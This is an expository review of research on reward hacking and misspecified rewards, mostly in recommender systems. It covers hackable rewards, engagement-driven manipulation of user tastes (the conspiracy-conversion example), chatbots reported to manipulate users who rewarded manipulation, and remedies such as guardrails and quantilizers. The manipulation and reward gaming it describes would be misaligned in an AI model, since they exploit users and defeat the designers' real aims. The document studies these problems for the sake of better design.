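*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a designer can safely use a reward that is simpler than her real aim. It calls such a reward "hackable" if some change of policy would raise it while lowering the true reward.

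In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no change that raises it leaves fewer rooms clean. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it is higher when the attic alone is clean than when both the bedroom and the kitchen are. As a rule of thumb, the things left out of a reward should together matter less than any single thing in it.

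Safety is much harder to achieve when policies can choose at random. The online shop can show a lamp, a kettle or a coat, and a reward of 1 per sale ranks the three products in the same order as margin net of returns, with the kettle first and the lamp last. But the shop could also show the kettle to a random 60% of visitors and the lamp to the other 40%. This mixture sells to 2.2% of visitors, compared with 2% for the coat, but earns 19p a visitor instead of 20p. Switching from the coat to the mixture would raise the reward and lower the profit.

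Skalse and colleagues prove that if every such mixture is allowed, a simplified reward is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if it treats all policies as equally good, which makes it useless. Looking only at policies that come close to the highest reward doesn't help. With a finite list of policies, however, some useful reward is always safe without matching the true ranking exactly.

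Real systems can do better than the theorem suggests because they search far fewer policies. Pinterest's system, for example, chose from 49 combinations of weights. The definition is also strict, since a reward counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, whether or not the optimiser ever compares them. The shop's sales reward is hackable, but maximising it still leads the shop to the right product, the kettle.

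Skalse and colleagues accept that engineers have usually avoided reward hacking by taking some care. But they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately gave systems imperfect rewards and saw hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments of this kind, the true reward at first rose along with the imperfect one, then dropped sharply. A reward that has worked well with one optimiser may therefore fail when a stronger optimiser finds new policies.

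### Users who watch more than they want to

A platform that tries to serve its users may still misread them, because people do not always do what they want to do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because a guest keeps emptying it, even though the guest may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

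Their model divides a user's mind in two. An impulsive part moves on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting. A considered part decides whether to visit at all and knows when she has had enough, but it can end the visit only when the impulsive part isn't tempted. The model treats her considered wishes as what she really wants:

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

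Here v is the average value of an item while she still wants to be there, and W is the value of what she could be doing instead. q is the chance that she still wants more after each item, and p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", is the chance that the item tempts her to carry on regardless.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1, and a platform tries two ways of lengthening her visits:

| | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
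|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Content that interests her for longer | 14 | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| Content that is harder to put down | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 11 items to 15, so the platform can't tell from session length which one helped her. If the content became any harder to put down, she would expect visiting to leave her worse off and would quit. The platform would record a steady rise in engagement followed by a sudden drop to zero.

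Tempting content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of an item rises with p, from 1.5 up to a limit of 2.5, and she still wants ten items on average. Her benefit is then highest when sessions last about 12 items. It falls to zero at about 24 items, the longest sessions she will accept. The model assumes she judges the average visit correctly. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay could end every visit worse off and still keep coming back.

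Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, suggests that impulsive reactions have so much influence on what algorithms learn because they are easier to predict than considered ones. They are quicker, more frequent and more alike from person to person. The paper reports no new experiment, but its argument fits the finding that X's ranked feed promoted political posts that its readers said they did not want.

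Users can try to teach the algorithm what they want by ignoring tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses how hard this is. Suppose someone wants calm music while she works, but a favourite singer keeps her listening for ten songs and calm music for only four. An algorithm that maximises listening will keep offering the singer unless she refuses more than 60% of the time. She gives something up with each refusal and benefits only later, so the strategy works only for people who look far enough ahead. A button for signalling strong disinterest makes it much easier, even if it takes an extra click.

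### Rewards that favour changing people's tastes

Companies often extend a reward over weeks or months to capture delayed effects, such as users learning to ignore ads. With a long horizon, a system can also increase its reward by changing what users like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one earns a reward of −100 but turns him into a believer, and each one after that earns 100, so ten in a row earn a total of 800. A system that looks only one step ahead leaves Bob alone, but one that looks three or more steps ahead gets the highest total by converting him.

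Recommenders that maximise total engagement have this kind of reward, because they count each click according to the user's tastes at the time. Judging everything by Bob's original tastes would protect him here, but if he had started as a believer, the same rule would favour keeping him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either permits harmful influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. Shortening the horizon weakens some incentives to influence people but can create others.

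*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation of how a recommender's time horizon affects users' tastes. A recommender trained for long-run engagement pushed simulated users towards a single taste, and one trained for short-term engagement did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers trained a third recommender with a penalty for moving tastes away from how they would develop under random recommendations. On their measure, the long-run recommender was 35% worse than the short-term one, which was 40% worse than the penalised one. The penalised recommender still produced engagement.

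This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but the researchers said nobody had yet measured how strongly it affects real people. The penalty also depends on a debatable baseline, since tastes that develop under random recommendations are not necessarily better. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences relative to a baseline, and notes that the right baseline depends on culture and stage of life.

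### Creators who respond to the reward

Facebook's reward for comments pressured publishers to write divisive posts. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2026) shows that creators can also let quality slip when the reward leaves nothing out. In the paper's model, the platform's reward is the benefit to the user, and creators choose how much effort to put into each new piece. The platform uses a standard learning algorithm that gradually favours creators whose past work was good.

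The algorithm learns too slowly. As data builds up, it makes smaller adjustments, so a good piece does less to increase its creator's future recommendations. Suppose a recommendation is worth 1 to a creator, effort e reduces her payoff by e², and she values each round half as much as the one before. With a typical schedule of adjustments, she will put in no more than about 0.1 units of effort in round 100 and 0.01 in round 10,000.

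Hu and colleagues' remedy is to stop recommending any creator whose quality falls below a threshold. With ten creators and the same costs, a threshold of about 0.22 keeps effort at that level until the last round. A much higher threshold would fail, because creators would rather lose their future recommendations than meet it. The platform also has to know the quality of everyone's work, including work it did not recommend.

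### When engagement and benefit go together

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions are a good sign if no content is moreish and the only change is that people stay interested for longer. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) goes further and describes a platform that can nearly maximise engagement and benefit to users at the same time.

In one example, a platform recommends two items at a time. Everyone likes popular items moderately, and a small group loves niche items, but the platform doesn't know who belongs to that group. If the group is small enough, showing two popular items every time maximises engagement. The platform could instead start with one item of each kind and drop the niche item if the user seems uninterested. With a discount factor of 0.99, this policy produces 0.12% less engagement but gives users 53.4% more benefit. Engagement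 falls only slightly because anyone who dislikes the niche item can still choose the popular one.

This result weakens the claim that companies must choose between engagement and their users' interests. But a system that maximises engagement alone would still select the policy that is worse for users to gain 0.12% in engagement, and YouTube has launched changes for smaller gains. The size of the benefit to users also depends on extreme tastes. If 1% of users love niche items, the model assigns those items a value of 99 for them, compared with 1 for a popular item. In simulations with other distributions of tastes, Besbes and colleagues again found that users could benefit substantially with very little loss of engagement.

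*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates societies in which people either cooperate or cheat, copy neighbours who do well, and ask a recommender for new contacts when a neighbour cheats. One recommender was rewarded for the number of requests, a measure of engagement, and another for the number of cooperators at the end. People surrounded by cheats make more requests, so rewarding requests favours a society of cheats. Recommenders rewarded this way generally left few cooperators, but in networks of 30 people the best of them left about half the people cooperating. An engagement reward is therefore not always disastrous, even when it conflicts with the social goal, though the recommender rewarded for cooperation still did better.

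### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. In reinforcement learning, the reward strengthens whatever patterns of computation led to it. The trained system doesn't have to have the reward as a goal, or even represent it. A chatbot that scored well for praising business plans may have learned only to praise business plans. It would keep praising them without a reward model, and might have no tendency to tamper with its own scores.

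The argument applies to trained language models such as Taobao's, but not to Instagram's ranking formula or a search engine's ad auction. Those two systems compute a score for each option and choose by that score, so the score is what they maximise.

Turner's argument limits what the theorems can predict about trained models. The theorems concern policies that get more reward, but training can reinforce only behaviour the system has tried, and it often stops well short of the best policy. Omissions from the reward can still cause harm. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to manipulate the 2% of users who rewarded manipulation, and the harm to those users would be the same whether or not the chatbots had approval as a goal.

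### What each remedy requires

Adding the missing term to the reward does not always fix the problem. Suppose the newsletter's publisher finds a way to measure accuracy and sets the reward to appeal + w × accuracy. If w is less than 1, the optimiser still spends all ten hours on appeal. If w is more than 1, it spends all ten on accuracy, and the value is again 2.40. For the optimiser to divide its hours between the two, the reward also needs diminishing returns, like those in the true value.

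Adding a missing attribute to a reward can also improve the result, even if the reward still leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The feed's value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. Rewarding only revenue and engagement quality, equally, can raise the total to 20 during optimisation, but the final total is 14.1. Adding diversity to the reward raises the final total to 17.3, and then adding well-being raises it to 20.

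Other remedies need different information:

| Remedy | What the company needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More terms | A measure of each missing aim, and a weight for it | Anything still missing can suffer |
| Guardrails | A measure of the thing to protect, and a limit | The optimiser may go right up to the limit |
| Caps | The point at which more of the rewarded thing stops being useful | Nothing directs the spare effort to the missing aim |
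| Surveys | Enough honest answers from typical users | People can't report harms they don't notice |
| Limited optimisation | Acceptable behaviour to start from, and a point at which to stop | The company also gives up good changes |
| Long-run holdout groups | Users who keep the old version for months or years | They detect harm only after it has happened |

A guardrail requiring at least five hours on accuracy gives the newsletter its best value, 3.58, but one requiring only two hours gives 3.30. If the reward stops counting appeal after five hours, the optimiser gains nothing by taking more time from accuracy, but it would score just as well if it wasted the other five hours. The publisher could survey readers to find out whether they enjoyed an issue, but many of them wouldn't know whether it was accurate.

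*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that propose limiting optimisation, including Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on the "quantilizer". A quantilizer chooses at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one, so its expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. This limit is reassuring only if ordinary behaviour is very safe. The penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its earlier behaviour works on a similar principle.

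A holdout group can reveal slow changes in users, such as a gradual loss of trust, but not changes that reach everyone, such as angrier posts from publishers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend revising the reward as conditions change. When two hours of work on the newsletter go to appeal and eight to accuracy, a little more time on appeal is worth three times as much as the same time on accuracy, so the publisher should reward appeal. At five hours each, the two are worth the same, and she should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this approach improves the outcome if the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often people revise the reward. If the optimiser could ruin accuracy for a tiny gain in appeal before anyone reacted, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off at once.

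Companies can also try to influence users directly instead of changing the reward. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed randomly chosen users clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the week of the campaign. The researchers suggest that the clips revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had missed, so it began to show these users more celebrity videos. The random assignment makes the rise convincing, but the evidence for the explanation is less direct. Use remained higher for weeks after the reminders stopped, so a test that ended with the campaign would have missed part of the effect.
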